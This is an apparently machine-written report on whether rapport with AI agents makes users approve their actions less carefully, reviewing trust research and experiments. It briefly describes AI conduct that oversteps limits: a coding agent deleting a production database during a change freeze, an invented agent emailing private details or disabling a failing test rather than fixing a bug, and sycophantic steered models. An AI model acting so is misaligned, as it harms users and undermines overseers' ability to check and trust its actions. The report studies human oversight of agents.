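# Does friendly conversation with an AI agent make users check its actions less carefully?

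## Assistants that both talk and act, and what approving an action involves

An AI agent takes actions for a user, such as buying things, sending email, deleting files or running code, while a plain chatbot only answers. Several large AI companies now sell both in one product, so the assistant that a person talks to about their day may also have access to their inbox and credit card. Before doing something consequential, such an agent usually shows an approval prompt, where the user can allow or refuse that particular action. This safeguard works only if the user looks at what they are approving. Friendly conversation can lead people to trust each other, and people who trust tend to check less. We don't know whether the same thing happens between users and agents, or whether more bad actions get through as a result. Nobody appears to have run an experiment that varied how close users felt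 to an agent and then measured what they let it do, so the evidence has to come from studies of parts of the process.

### Three approvals in one evening

In an invented case, Ana, a software developer, tells her personal agent about a hard week on a Thursday evening. Her father is in the hospital in another city, and a release at work has slipped because of a bug she can't find. She had mentioned his operation the week before, and the agent replies kindly and asks how it went. After they chat for twenty minutes, three approval prompts appear in the same thread. The agent proposes to buy a $148 train ticket for Saturday, email her manager to ask for two more days, and change the failing code.

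Before approving the ticket purchase, a careful user would check the date, the direction of travel, the seller, the total with fees, the card and the refund terms. She would also consider whether she wanted a ticket at all. Ana said she wished she could be with her father, which is not an instruction to buy anything. In this report, overreach means an action that goes beyond what the user asked for, even if every detail of it is correct.

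The email takes more thought. Ana has to check whether it goes to her manager alone or to the whole team, whether she can keep the promise of two days, and whether it mentions the hospital. An email that explained the delay by her father's illness would be accurate and sympathetic, but it might tell her manager something she had told only the agent, which a spelling or fact check would not catch.

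She would read the changed lines of code to see whether they fix the bug or only switch off the test that exposed it. If the prompt also covers a command, she would want to know whether the command runs on a copy of the data or on the system customers are using.

xAI, which offers agents of its own, condenses this kind of checking into advice to review the "target, scope, and values" of an action before approving it. The company's documentation adds that an approval governs only the proposed action and does not reverse work the agent has already completed. How much checking an action deserves depends on what could go wrong and on how easily the user could undo it. OpenAI used those two criteria in its *Operator System Card*, the safety document for an earlier agent, where the example was a purchase of the wrong pair of shoes. By that standard Ana's email probably needs the most care of the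 three, although it costs nothing, because she can't recall it once her manager has read it.

Judging an action therefore differs from judging an answer. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) points out that the user has to decide whether the output is correct and also whether the agent should have taken the action at all. The hospital email is correct, but the agent may not have been authorized to send it.

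### Personal agents in late 2026

Ana's evening is possible with existing technology. OpenAI announced its Dots on September 29, 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Each Dot works on a separate cloud computer, where it can browse the web, and plugins link it to over 4,000 apps, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. People can talk to the same Dot through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams. OpenAI draws the Dots as colorful, fuzzy characters that users can name. Their tasks include arranging travel, budgeting, and writing and debugging code, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, likened a Dot to "an AI helper that always has your back" in the keynote covered by CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. At first, only the more expensive plans included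 Dots. OpenAI opened them to its $20-a-month subscribers on December 2, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*.

Meta had launched its own agent, Muse, three weeks before Dots. At launch, adults in the United States could message it in a separate app or in WhatsApp (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Meta promises in *Introducing Muse* that talking to the agent "works just like messaging another person" and that Muse can act on details a person mentioned only once. Muse has a mascot called Jolly, and it soon became the top free iPhone app in the country (Azhar, 2026, *Your agent, whose interests?*). Developers have worked in a similar way for longer, using coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which edit files and run commands in the same thread where the developer asks questions and complains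 about the bug.

All these companies build in approvals, but users largely decide how many prompts they see. Meta has Muse check with users before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and lets them choose whether it can only read their mail or also send it. In ChatGPT, an approval card describes the app and the proposed action. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists the possible responses, which range from declining, to allowing the action once, to "Always allow". The last is a standing permission, which approves a whole class of actions in advance so that no prompt appears later. OpenAI doesn't offer it to members of managed workspaces or for actions that need additional safety review.

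Purchases get stricter treatment for now. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the company's payment system for agents requires a security check for every purchase. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. The scan shows that the right person approved the purchase, but not that they read details such as the date on a ticket. OpenAI also expects users to delegate more over time, so even this prompt may become rarer.

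If an agent acts without asking for approval, even a careful user can't check the action beforehand. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on changes, and the founder learned of it afterward. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) include the case among 695 documented incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* and conclude that what a person can see, stop or undo depends on how much the agent does between the points where the user is involved. The same model can be easy or hard to supervise depending on how it is set up.

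### Warmth, rapport, trust, reliance and scrutiny

Everyday speech and some studies use "warmth" and "rapport" interchangeably. Warmth is a friendly style that a designer gives the assistant's messages, as when the agent asks Ana about the operation. Rapport is the user's sense of ease, liking and mutual understanding, built up in conversation. Warmth may or may not produce rapport. Ana could find the question touching, or find it cloying and wish the agent would get back to the bug. A developer might also build some rapport over months with a coding agent whose messages are never warm.

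Trust is the user's attitude that the agent will help achieve their goals when they can't be sure of the outcome. Reliance is the behavior of accepting what the agent says or does. The two often go together, but Ana might distrust the agent and still approve the ticket because she has a taxi waiting, or trust it completely and still read every line of code because her employer requires it. Overreliance means accepting what the agent does when it is wrong. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but they need a record of what people accepted to measure reliance.

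Scrutiny includes both the effort a user puts into judging an action and how well the user tells good actions from bad ones. A user who spends a minute on each prompt and then approves all of them has made an effort but hasn't told good actions from bad. Refusing every prompt doesn't do so either, and it makes the agent useless because it blocks the good actions along with the bad. So neither the time spent on a prompt nor the share of prompts refused is enough to measure scrutiny.

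### What friendliness is evidence of

The standard account of trust in machines comes from John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review written with systems such as autopilots and industrial controls in mind. Lee and See were concerned with calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how reliable a machine is at the task in hand. People who trust automation too much use it where it fails, and people who trust it too little ignore it when it would have helped.

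Lee and See held that trust is based on performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and how reliably it has done it. In Ana's case, that includes whether the agent has booked the right trains before. Process is how the system works and whether its methods suit the task, such as whether the agent looked up the timetable or guessed. Purpose is why the system's designers built it and whether that intention fits what the user wants. For Ana, this concerns whom the agent is working for.

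A kind conversation is mostly relevant to judging the agent's purpose. It gives Ana the impression that the agent is on her side, which matters when she considers whether it would try to cheat her. She learns very little from it about whether the agent can read a timetable or tell a bug from a failing test, because a well-phrased sentence of sympathy mainly shows that the model can write well. But if the agent had confused her father with her brother halfway through the chat, she would have learned something about its memory, and she might reasonably have checked the email more carefully.

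Pochampally and colleagues also draw on a model of trust by Roger Mayer and others, which supports the same conclusion. It divides trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Pochampally and colleagues connect ability with the quality of the agent's output, and integrity with whether it stays within what the user authorized. Friendliness suggests benevolence, but it doesn't imply ability or integrity.

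Even as evidence of purpose, warmth is weaker from an agent than from a friend. A friend's kindness takes time and attention, and it is selective. A company can make its agent equally kind to every user, whatever the product is for. Azhar asks whose interests Muse serves, since such an agent may come to stand between its users and everything they buy, and the charm of its mascot, Jolly, can't answer that question. Meta has also offered more useful evidence, about process. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains the agent's inner workings so that readers can judge "how — and how much" to trust it. But it takes twenty minutes to read, and far more users have probably met Jolly than read it.

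### How rapport could lower scrutiny

A friendly relationship can lead to careless approval in at least four ways. This is a working division, not one taken from a published theory. Separating them is useful because a study designed to detect one can easily miss another.

The most obvious route is that the user comes to think errors are less likely. Ana likes the agent, so she assumes the date is right. In *When Human-AI Interactions Become Parasocial*, Maeda and Quan-Haase (2024) write that friendly interactions can inspire "unearned trust" in a chatbot's outputs. They distinguish affective trust, which grows from a sense of safety and dependability, from cognitive trust, which grows from a sense of competence. On this route, affective trust substitutes for cognitive trust. The paper is a conceptual review about answers and information rather than actions, so it gives a reason to expect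 the effect but doesn't measure it.

Checking or refusing may also feel rude. The agent has just comforted Ana, and pressing "Deny" three times in a row could feel like a snub. She might notice that the email mentions the hospital and send it anyway because the draft seemed so well meant. Maeda and Quan-Haase cite work by B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass in which users adopted polite language with computers that they had found helpful. They add that habit or playfulness can produce such behavior in people who know they are using software. Saying "please" to a computer is still very different from paying for the wrong ticket, and research would have to establish how different.

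The pace of conversation can also make users check less carefully. Most turns in a chat are short and need only a quick reply, so users may answer an approval prompt that arrives mid-conversation just as quickly, with something like "sounds good". Ana may approve an action without changing her opinion of the agent's reliability, because she doesn't stop to apply it. Maeda and Quan-Haase similarly argue that design choices can turn users' attention away from whether the content is true and toward whether the conversational partner seems trustworthy. The effect of pace is easy to confuse with approval fatigue, the decline in attention when there are many prompts, which can happen without any friendliness.

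Finally, a user at ease may grant standing permissions, after which the agent acts without asking. In *OpenAI’s Dots* (2026), the reviewer John Voorhees describes naming his Dot Puck, finding that its requests for access "felt natural", and growing comfortable with expanding what Puck was allowed to do. This is one person's first week, and Voorhees credits the pacing of the requests, not any fondness for the character, but it does show that expanding permissions can be pleasant. A count of careless approvals would miss this problem, because the user approves once, perhaps after careful thought, and the bad action comes a month later without a prompt.

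Friendly conversation could also make users check actions more carefully. A user who feels at ease may ask "wait, why the 9:40?" when a stiffer interface would have left them vaguely uneasy, with only two buttons to choose from. They may also object more freely because, after many patient replies, they expect another. Long conversation also shows the user more of the agent's mistakes. If these effects are stronger than the four routes, rapport would improve scrutiny, and a company that made its agent colder for safety would be doing harm. The most likely result may be that some users become more casual and others more inquisitive, and an average across all users would hide both changes.

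### The chain, and when checking less is right

The hypothesis is that friendly chat builds rapport, rapport raises trust, and trust makes users check actions less carefully, so they approve more bad ones. Each step can fail separately. Users may enjoy a friendly chat without feeling closer to the agent. They may feel close to it as company but still not trust it with money. They may also check less and lose nothing, because the actions they didn't check were fine.

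Strong evidence for one link is therefore weaker evidence for the whole chain than it seems. If each of the four links had a standardized effect of 0.5, which psychologists would call substantial, and influence ran linearly and only along the chain, the effect from one end to the other would be 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. But the chain leaves out other influences. Politeness and conversational pace can lower scrutiny without raising trust, so a study that finds equal trust in a friendly and a neutral agent has not shown that users check both equally well.

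Checking less is sometimes reasonable, because checking takes time. Roughly, a check is worth making when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability that the action is bad, *d* is the chance that the check would reveal a bad action, *L* is the loss if a bad action went through, and *c* is the value of the time the check takes. Suppose a bad ticket would cost Ana $148 and looking at the details catches four errors in five. If the agent gets one ticket in fifty wrong, the look is worth about $2.40 to her, which easily justifies half a minute. If it gets one in a thousand wrong, the look is worth about 12 cents, and she can reasonably skip it.

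So an agent's good track record, meaning its past performance as the user has seen it, justifies lighter checking because it is evidence about *p*. Rapport may change Ana's estimate of *p*, but it doesn't change *p* itself. However, a long conversation can also give the agent information that makes its actions better. Ana might then be right to check less after a friendly month, because of what the agent had learned about her rather than how well they got on.

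A good track record is also weaker evidence than it feels. Twenty faultless purchases are compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true error rate of almost 14 percent, and it would take about 3,000 to support a rate of one in a thousand. Those purchases are also little evidence of how well the agent handles email or code. And the record counts only the errors that the user noticed, so someone who has stopped checking will see a clean record even if the agent is making mistakes. The incidents that Wang and colleagues collected include cases in which supervision lapsed while the system was still performing as expected.

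## From small talk to four weeks of conversation: experiments that build rapport

The worry about friendly agents is based on the assumption that a machine can make people feel closer to it by talking with them, and that they then trust it more. Researchers have been testing this assumption for about 25 years. Early researchers hoped it was true because they were building software to sell apartments or encourage exercise, and they expected the software to work better if people trusted it.

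### A realtor that talked about the weather

*Relational Agents* (Bickmore and Cassell, 2001) describes REA, a life-size animated realtor on a projection screen at the MIT Media Lab. Like human realtors, REA chatted with clients before bringing up money. The program kept a running score of how close it was to the user, which rose as REA made small talk, and each topic required a minimum score. REA might remark that Boston was more expensive than it used to be before asking what the user could afford. After many of these remarks, the program registered that the user had answered but ignored what they said. The score was therefore closer to a count of friendly remarks than a measure of whether users felt close to REA.

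To test whether REA's small talk built trust, Bickmore and Cassell asked 18 people, mostly students, to play someone looking for an apartment. A hidden operator ran REA from scripts, which was faster than relying on speech recognition. Some participants got small talk and others got only business, and all then filled in a standard trust questionnaire. Small talk made essentially no difference to introverts' trust. Extraverts trusted REA less than introverts did when there was no small talk, and small talk raised their trust to about the introverts' level. But the four groups, split by personality and version, averaged fewer than five people each, so a few unusual participants could have produced the pattern.

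REA also showed each participant an apartment that cost 50 percent more than their stated budget and said the price was negotiable. Participants then wrote on the questionnaire what they would pay. Someone with a budget of $1,000 who offered $1,200 for a $1,500 apartment had moved 40 percent of the way to the asking price. Small talk had no significant effect on the offers. Bickmore and Cassell had expected it to raise them, citing work by Youngme Moon in which people who had exchanged confidences with a computer became more likely to buy a product from it.

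Bickmore and Cassell's larger follow-up, *Social Dialogue with Embodied Conversational Agents*, made the result on trust look weaker too. Fifty-eight people either saw REA on a screen or spoke to it by telephone. Extraverts again trusted REA more when it made small talk, but only on the screen, and the statistical test fell just short of the usual threshold. Bickmore and Cassell concluded that their earlier interpretation "needs to be revised". REA looked away a lot and smiled little, so when it also made no small talk, it came across as a consistent introvert. Introverts trusted that version more than the other versions, and extraverts trusted it less. People may have preferred a machine that resembled them, in which case small talk hadn't built trust.

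Extraverts made higher offers when they could see REA, and introverts made higher offers by phone, although this result was also only suggestive. Trust didn't seem to explain the pattern. Bickmore and Cassell suggested that participants may have let their liking for REA sway them because no one was actually going to rent an apartment. They were drawing on a theory of persuasion in which a likable source influences people much more when a decision matters little to them than when it matters a lot. If the same is true of approvals, Ana's fondness for her agent would affect her decision about a small purchase more than her decision about the email to her manager. Laboratory studies with pretend money would also exaggerate the problem.

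### A month with Laura, and an hour with a robot arm

REA's users met it only once, but four years later Bickmore and Picard reported the first month-long experiment of this kind in *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships*. They randomly assigned 101 people to an exercise program with no adviser, with a businesslike animated adviser called Laura, or with a friendlier Laura. Those with an adviser talked to it for about ten minutes a day, choosing replies from menus. The friendly Laura chatted about school and the weather, made jokes, sympathized with people who felt unwell, and referred to earlier conversations.

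After almost four weeks, people with the friendly Laura rated their bond with it at 4.64 out of 7, compared with 4.33 for the businesslike version. They also liked it more and were more eager to continue working with it. On the last day, the program offered a choice of farewells, and 69 percent of the friendly group chose to tell Laura they would miss it, compared with 35 percent of the businesslike group. Three people, all from the friendly group, pleaded with the experimenters to leave the system running.

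Bickmore and Picard used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction and make it easier for such a difference to reach significance. The difference in bond scores at four weeks would also have been significant in a two-sided test, but the difference after the first week would not. The bond questions mix liking with trust, so the higher scores don't show that people trusted Laura's judgment more. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how far they agreed with Laura about goals or what they should be doing.

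They didn't exercise differently either. Rapport might therefore change what people say about a machine without changing what they do, but exercise is an imperfect comparison for approving an agent's actions. Following Laura's advice meant going for a walk, while following an agent's recommendation often means pressing a button. Tiredness might make people less likely to follow friendly advice to walk but more likely to approve a friendly request. Bickmore and Picard warned that agents which earn trust over time could give marketers "more potent means of persuasion" than ordinary advertising.

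REA and Laura both had faces and bodies, so it was unclear how much of the effect came from conversation. *See You Later, Alligator* (Pineda, Brown and Huang, 2025) used an industrial robot arm with neither. Its 58 participants built a structure from plastic pipes and had to ask the robot for some of the pieces. With half of them the robot only confirmed requests, while with the other half it also made small talk, which a language model generated from the conversation so far and the participant's interests.

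People rated the talkative robot about two and a half standard deviations higher for rapport. That is a very large difference for a psychology experiment, although the other robot had given people little to feel rapport with. All 29 people who worked with the talkative robot answered its small talk, seventeen asked it questions of their own, and seventeen exchanged goodbyes with it. The talkative robot's group took longer to finish, but the extra time was idle time, and they spent the same amount of time working. They weren't significantly less bored or more eager to work with the robot again.

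A longer task therefore doesn't mean more careful work. If people take longer over approvals when they are chatting with an agent, they may be spending the extra time on the chat. Pineda and colleagues also collected a few remarks that bear on whether refusing a friendly machine feels rude. One participant wanted to get the job done but kept answering the robot's questions, and couldn't explain why they hadn't just told it to hand over the piece. Another felt bad about cutting the conversation short when the task was over. Both had met the robot, an arm bolted to a table, less than an hour before. Continuing to chat is a small courtesy, though, and they might have been less obliging if the robot had asked for something riskier, such as their credit card. Pineda and colleagues left for future research the question of whether rapport makes people more tolerant of a robot's errors.

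### Adjusting friendliness by degrees

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this question. The researchers wanted to vary in small steps how much a chatbot tried to form a relationship, while keeping its other abilities about the same. By "relationship-seeking" they meant humor, a personality, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, personal disclosures and signs of interest in the user. This goes beyond warmth, since an assistant could kindly ask Ana about her father's operation without claiming to have been in a hospital itself.

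Kirk and colleagues made the change inside the model, using a steering vector. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which it transforms in a series of layers before choosing the next word. A steering vector is another such list, which researchers add to the model's numbers at one layer to push its replies in a particular direction. To find the right vector, Kirk and colleagues used language models to generate thousands of pairs of replies, one seeking a relationship and the other avoiding it. They then adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding ones more likely.

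The steered model continues from *h* + λ*v*, where *h* is the model's numbers at that layer and *v* is the vector. At λ = +1 the model gets one full copy of the vector, at +0.5 it gets half a copy, at 0 it behaves as usual, and at −1 it becomes cold and formal. Kirk and colleagues steered the model instead of instructing it to be friendly because users can persuade a model to drop an instruction. In simulated conversations where the user asked for a different manner, models that relied on instructions changed by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model changed by less than a quarter of a point.

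In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults, representative of the population by age, gender and race, signed up to talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five doses between −1 and +1. They also randomized whether people discussed personal and emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the model had a memory of earlier conversations. About nine in ten of those who started talking to the model finished the month. For comparison, another 1,506 people had one conversation each.

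People who talked to the relationship-seeking versions felt closer to them, rating how connected and understood they felt 10.3 points higher on a 100-point scale than people who talked to the relationship-avoiding versions. They were also 6.0 points sadder when the week's conversations ended. This table compares the effects of the model's manner with those of the topic, which were quite different.

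| Rating by participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues (0–100) | Relationship-seeking model, compared with relationship-avoiding | Personal topics, compared with policy |
|---|---|---|
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Likable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
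| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |

The friendly manner had no statistically significant effect on how helpful participants rated the model. They rated helpfulness after every conversation, giving more than 37,000 ratings, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect runs from about −1.9 to +2.3 points. If the friendly manner did make the model seem more useful, the effect was very small.

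People felt closer to the friendly model and relied on it slightly more, but they did not find it any more useful. The worry about agents depends on this pattern. If people had also found the friendly model more helpful, they might have relied on it more because it was better.

The same result also counts against the idea that rapport makes users think errors are less likely. If it did, you'd expect people who felt close to the model to think it more competent. Helpfulness was the closest thing to competence that they rated, and helpfulness ratings didn't change. But a conversation about a difficult sister offers few chances to notice an error, so people might rate two models as equally helpful and still trust one more than the other to book a train. Kirk and colleagues didn't ask whether people would trust the models with tasks like that.

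They did find one false belief about what the model could do. Among participants whose model had no memory of earlier conversations, those with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13.2 points higher for seeming to remember them. A false belief like this could cause practical problems with an agent. Ana might leave out her father's city because she feels sure the agent knows it, and then not look closely at the destination on the ticket.

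### Moderate doses and fading appeal

More relationship-seeking didn't always produce more closeness. Engagement, attachment and the tendency to see the model as a friend all peaked at a multiplier of about +0.5. At +1, people liked the model less, and Kirk and colleagues compare their reaction to the discomfort that nearly human robots can cause. This helps to distinguish warmth from rapport, since too much warmth reduced rapport. A study comparing only a very effusive agent with a neutral one could therefore miss an effect that a moderately friendly agent would have, which is a good reason to use several degrees of warmth in new experiments.

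Commercial chatbots may already be near the peak. Kirk and colleagues gave the same test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had another model score how relationship-seeking the answers were. The median 2025 model scored about the same as their own model at a multiplier of 0.28, and scores had risen by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale.

The friendly versions also became a little less engaging over time, while the cold ones became more so. People rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Feelings of connection and understanding declined by an average of 1.7 points a week across all versions, and faster for the friendlier ones. At least in this trial, most of the rapport was there by the end of the first week, rather than building steadily over the month.

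Sadness at the end of each week's conversations, by contrast, rose over the month. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose their daily access, so it may be partly a reaction to saying goodbye. But people who had used the relationship-seeking versions also expressed 5.8 points more interest in future AI companionship, while a single conversation had no such effect a month later. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, described these patterns as "addiction-like" because people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues, more cautiously, classified 23 percent of participants as wanting the model more while liking it less. They estimated that one extra person would fall into this group for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. For 45 percent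 of participants, liking and wanting rose together.

An agent's users might therefore stop being charmed by it and still not want to give it up. They could be less willing to switch to another product after it makes a mistake, but they might also read its requests more critically than they did in the first week. It is unclear which of these matters more for approvals. A laboratory study in which people chat for ten minutes and then approve a few actions would capture only the start of the relationship.

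It is also unclear what produced the closeness. People may have felt understood partly because the model agreed with them. In separate tests, the vector made the model much more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Its sycophancy score rose from 37 percent at a multiplier of −1.5 to 89 percent at +1.5, though the trial used a narrower range of multipliers. An agent that readily agrees might also carry out a bad idea without objecting. Other experiments have tested whether people check the facts less when a chatbot is warm.

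### What "reliance" meant

The topic of conversation affected reliance about three times as much as the model's manner did, and its effect grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. People who talked about their troubles seemed to become more dependent on the model even though they rated it less helpful, which would be worrying for personal agents like Ana's.

Kirk and colleagues measured reliance by combining two weekly ratings, one of how much participants wished they could discuss problems or decisions with the AI between sessions and one of whether they had used its information or acted on its advice. Neither rating measures acceptance of an agent's actions. A conversation about your health or career also gives you more to act on than a debate about government policy in which the model always argues in favor, so much of the 8.6-point difference may have arisen because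 one group received advice it could use. The 2.7-point effect of the model's manner doesn't have this problem, because the topics were balanced across versions, but it is small and only just statistically significant.

Neither figure measures the quality of the advice. People who took it would score high whether it was sound or terrible, so the ratings can't separate reliance from overreliance. Participants also didn't approve any actions, so they had no bad ones to catch. People acting on advice have time to reconsider because they still have to do the thing themselves. A small increase in willingness might matter more with an agent, because the user only has to approve work that is ready to go.

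Participants did face one choice that involved giving up their own time. At the end, Kirk and colleagues told them that the servers would shut down and let them either leave immediately or stay to say goodbye. Pay was fixed, so staying earned them nothing extra, but 44 percent stayed. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single conversation, although people hadn't been randomly assigned to these two studies. People will apparently spend unpaid time being polite to software that is about to shut down, which makes it more plausible that refusing an agent's request could feel awkward. Yet the relationship-seeking models got no more goodbyes on average than the relationship-avoiding ones, because the most relationship-avoiding version also got a surprising number.

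People were also fairly comfortable confiding in every version of the model. Their average rating for sharing personal thoughts was 68 out of 100, well above the ratings for the other kinds of attachment, and a friendly manner added only 2.5 points. If a company made its agent more formal, a user would probably still tell it about the hospital, and the agent could still mention that in an email.

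Kirk and colleagues also had participants discuss giving part of a £5 bonus to charity each week, but they reserved those results for a separate paper. Even with a little real money at stake, this task would test persuasion rather than checking. It had no wrong answer, so if someone gave away £2 after a friendly chat, there would be no way to tell whether they had been generous or careless.

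## Are warm chatbots checked less? Experiments that disagree

Testing whether people check a friendly chatbot less requires a chatbot that is sometimes wrong and a way for participants to discover its mistakes. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) had both. Its chatbot only answered questions, so participants didn't approve any actions, but they did have to decide whether to accept something that might be wrong. That makes the experiment closer to Ana's situation than the experiments on rapport. It found a small effect of warmth that can be interpreted in more than one way, and other experiments have found no effect or the opposite effect.

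### A cheerful chatbot that was wrong half the time

The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each with the chatbot's answer already on the page. The questions were easy to get wrong. For example, one asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The answer was the Champawat tigress, but chatbots were liable to name a mosquito. Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones, assigned to the questions at random.

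Some participants saw answers in a neutral style, while others saw the same answers rewritten to be warm. The warm versions opened with "Amazing question!", included emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic together. Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, so even the neutral one seemed fairly friendly. A button on each page opened a Google search, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited, so Yazan and colleagues didn't have to rely on participants' memories.

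Most participants visited ordinary websites either for all six questions (82 people) or for none (63 people). The chatbot's warmth had no significant effect on whether they visited a website, consulted another AI tool or asked the chatbot a follow-up question. They looked things up about as often when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong, so they seem to have had little sense of which answers needed checking.

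Looking things up didn't necessarily help, either. People who visited more websites were no more accurate, although those who tended to consult other AI tools were. Yazan and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped as soon as one source agreed with the chatbot. Such sources were easy to find because the researchers had picked the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. A record of who opened a search page therefore measures people's effort to check, but not how well they evaluated what they found.

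The finding that warmth didn't change checking is also less certain than it sounds. So many people checked always or never that the chatbot's manner could have changed few decisions, and the estimate for website visits was in the direction of less checking of the warm chatbot. Participants visited websites for about 55 percent of the questions. Converted roughly into percentage points, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of warmth runs from 17 points less checking to 8 points more. A 17-point drop would matter a great deal if the chatbot could also spend money.

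The participants may have been unusual too. Most people who opened the survey gave up after the introduction, which Yazan and colleagues attribute to the browser extension. Those who stayed knew the extension was recording their visits, and the page in front of them encouraged them to search, whereas someone approving a train ticket on a phone has neither reminder.

### More agreement, with right answers as well as wrong ones

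Warmth did seem to make participants more likely to give the chatbot's answer when it was wrong. The coefficient was 0.72 (p = .030), meaning warmth about doubled the odds of agreeing. Someone with an even chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67 percent chance of accepting it from the warm one.

Yazan and colleagues think that warmth sways people when they are uncertain. A participant whose search results contradict the chatbot has to decide which to believe, and a friendly tone may push them toward the chatbot without their noticing. If so, warmth in agents would be a problem, because it would have the most influence just when the user had reason to object.

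But the coefficient for correct answers was almost the same, at 0.66 (p = .057). The two results fell just either side of the usual threshold for significance, and Yazan and colleagues didn't test whether they differed. Warmth may simply have made people a little more agreeable whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Even that is uncertain, because the effect wasn't significant when they analyzed all the answers together (p = .077). Of the eight main estimates, which also covered accuracy and the three kinds of checking, only the one for agreement with wrong answers was significant, and one such result in eight could easily be chance.

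There is also little evidence that the influence was unconscious. When Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven mentioned its warmth, and four of those saw it as a reason to trust the chatbot less. Participants who didn't mention warmth may have been swayed without realizing it, or may not have cared about the tone.

Warmth didn't significantly reduce accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong, even though everyone who agreed with its answers to those questions was wrong. Each question had four options, so some of the people who accepted the warm chatbot's mistake might otherwise have made a different one. Approval prompts leave less room for swapping one mistake for another, because if Ana refuses a bad purchase, she has stopped it, whatever her reason. A similar rise in agreement could therefore do more damage with an agent.

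If warmth increases agreement with right and wrong answers equally, it makes people more lenient without making them worse at telling the two apart. Suppose a user approves 80 percent of an agent's good actions and 40 percent of its bad ones, and warmth doubles the odds of approval for both. The user now approves 89 percent of the good actions and 57 percent of the bad. If 20 of every 1,000 actions are bad, about 11 of them get through instead of 8, but the user wrongly refuses about 109 good actions instead of 196.

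That might be a good tradeoff for calendar entries, which are easy to undo, but a bad one for deleting databases. Yazan and colleagues' chatbot was wrong half the time, so accepting its answers more readily was about as likely to help as to hurt. With a more reliable agent, leniency would usually help, and the harm would come from a few bad approvals.

### Trust and checking, in which order?

Trust predicted checking much better than warmth did. Participants who rated AI chatbots as reliable and dependable were far less likely to visit a website and more likely to ask the same chatbot another question. They also agreed with the chatbot more, which made them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

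Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as an attitude people already had, but they measured it after the six questions. By then the chatbot had given everyone three wrong answers, and the people who looked things up had the best chance of finding that out. So checking may have lowered their trust, instead of low trust leading them to check. Both probably happened to some extent, and a questionnaire at the end can't separate them. The questionnaire was also about AI chatbots in general, so it wouldn't show whether someone had come to trust this one because it was nice to them.

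### Warmth as a disadvantage

The same three researchers then ran a larger experiment in which warmth seemed to backfire. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people in the UK read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. A panel of experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve the budget and how confident they were in the experts, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

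The assistant made the same arguments to everyone, but its manner varied. The warm versions praised participants' questions and used emojis. Some versions also tailored the explanations to each participant's job, studies or hobbies, with analogies from that field.

| Assistant in the budget experiment by Yazan and colleagues | Average fall in confidence in the experts (points) | Initial approvers who switched to rejecting the budget |
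|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 | 54% |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 | 56% |

Without tailoring, the warm assistant was clearly less persuasive than the neutral one. With tailoring, it was more persuasive, but not significantly so, and averaged over both conditions warmth made no significant difference. The negative effect of warmth without tailoring is also uncertain, because the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a standardized effect of 0.20 and the estimate was only 0.15. When a study finds an effect smaller than it could reliably detect, the estimate is often too large, so a repeat might well find a smaller effect.

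Warmth had even less effect on decisions. More than half of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, whatever its style. This counts as reliance, because they followed the assistant's advice over the experts'. But the scenario had no correct answer, so their reliance couldn't be classed as overreliance. The choice also carried no real risk of flooding.

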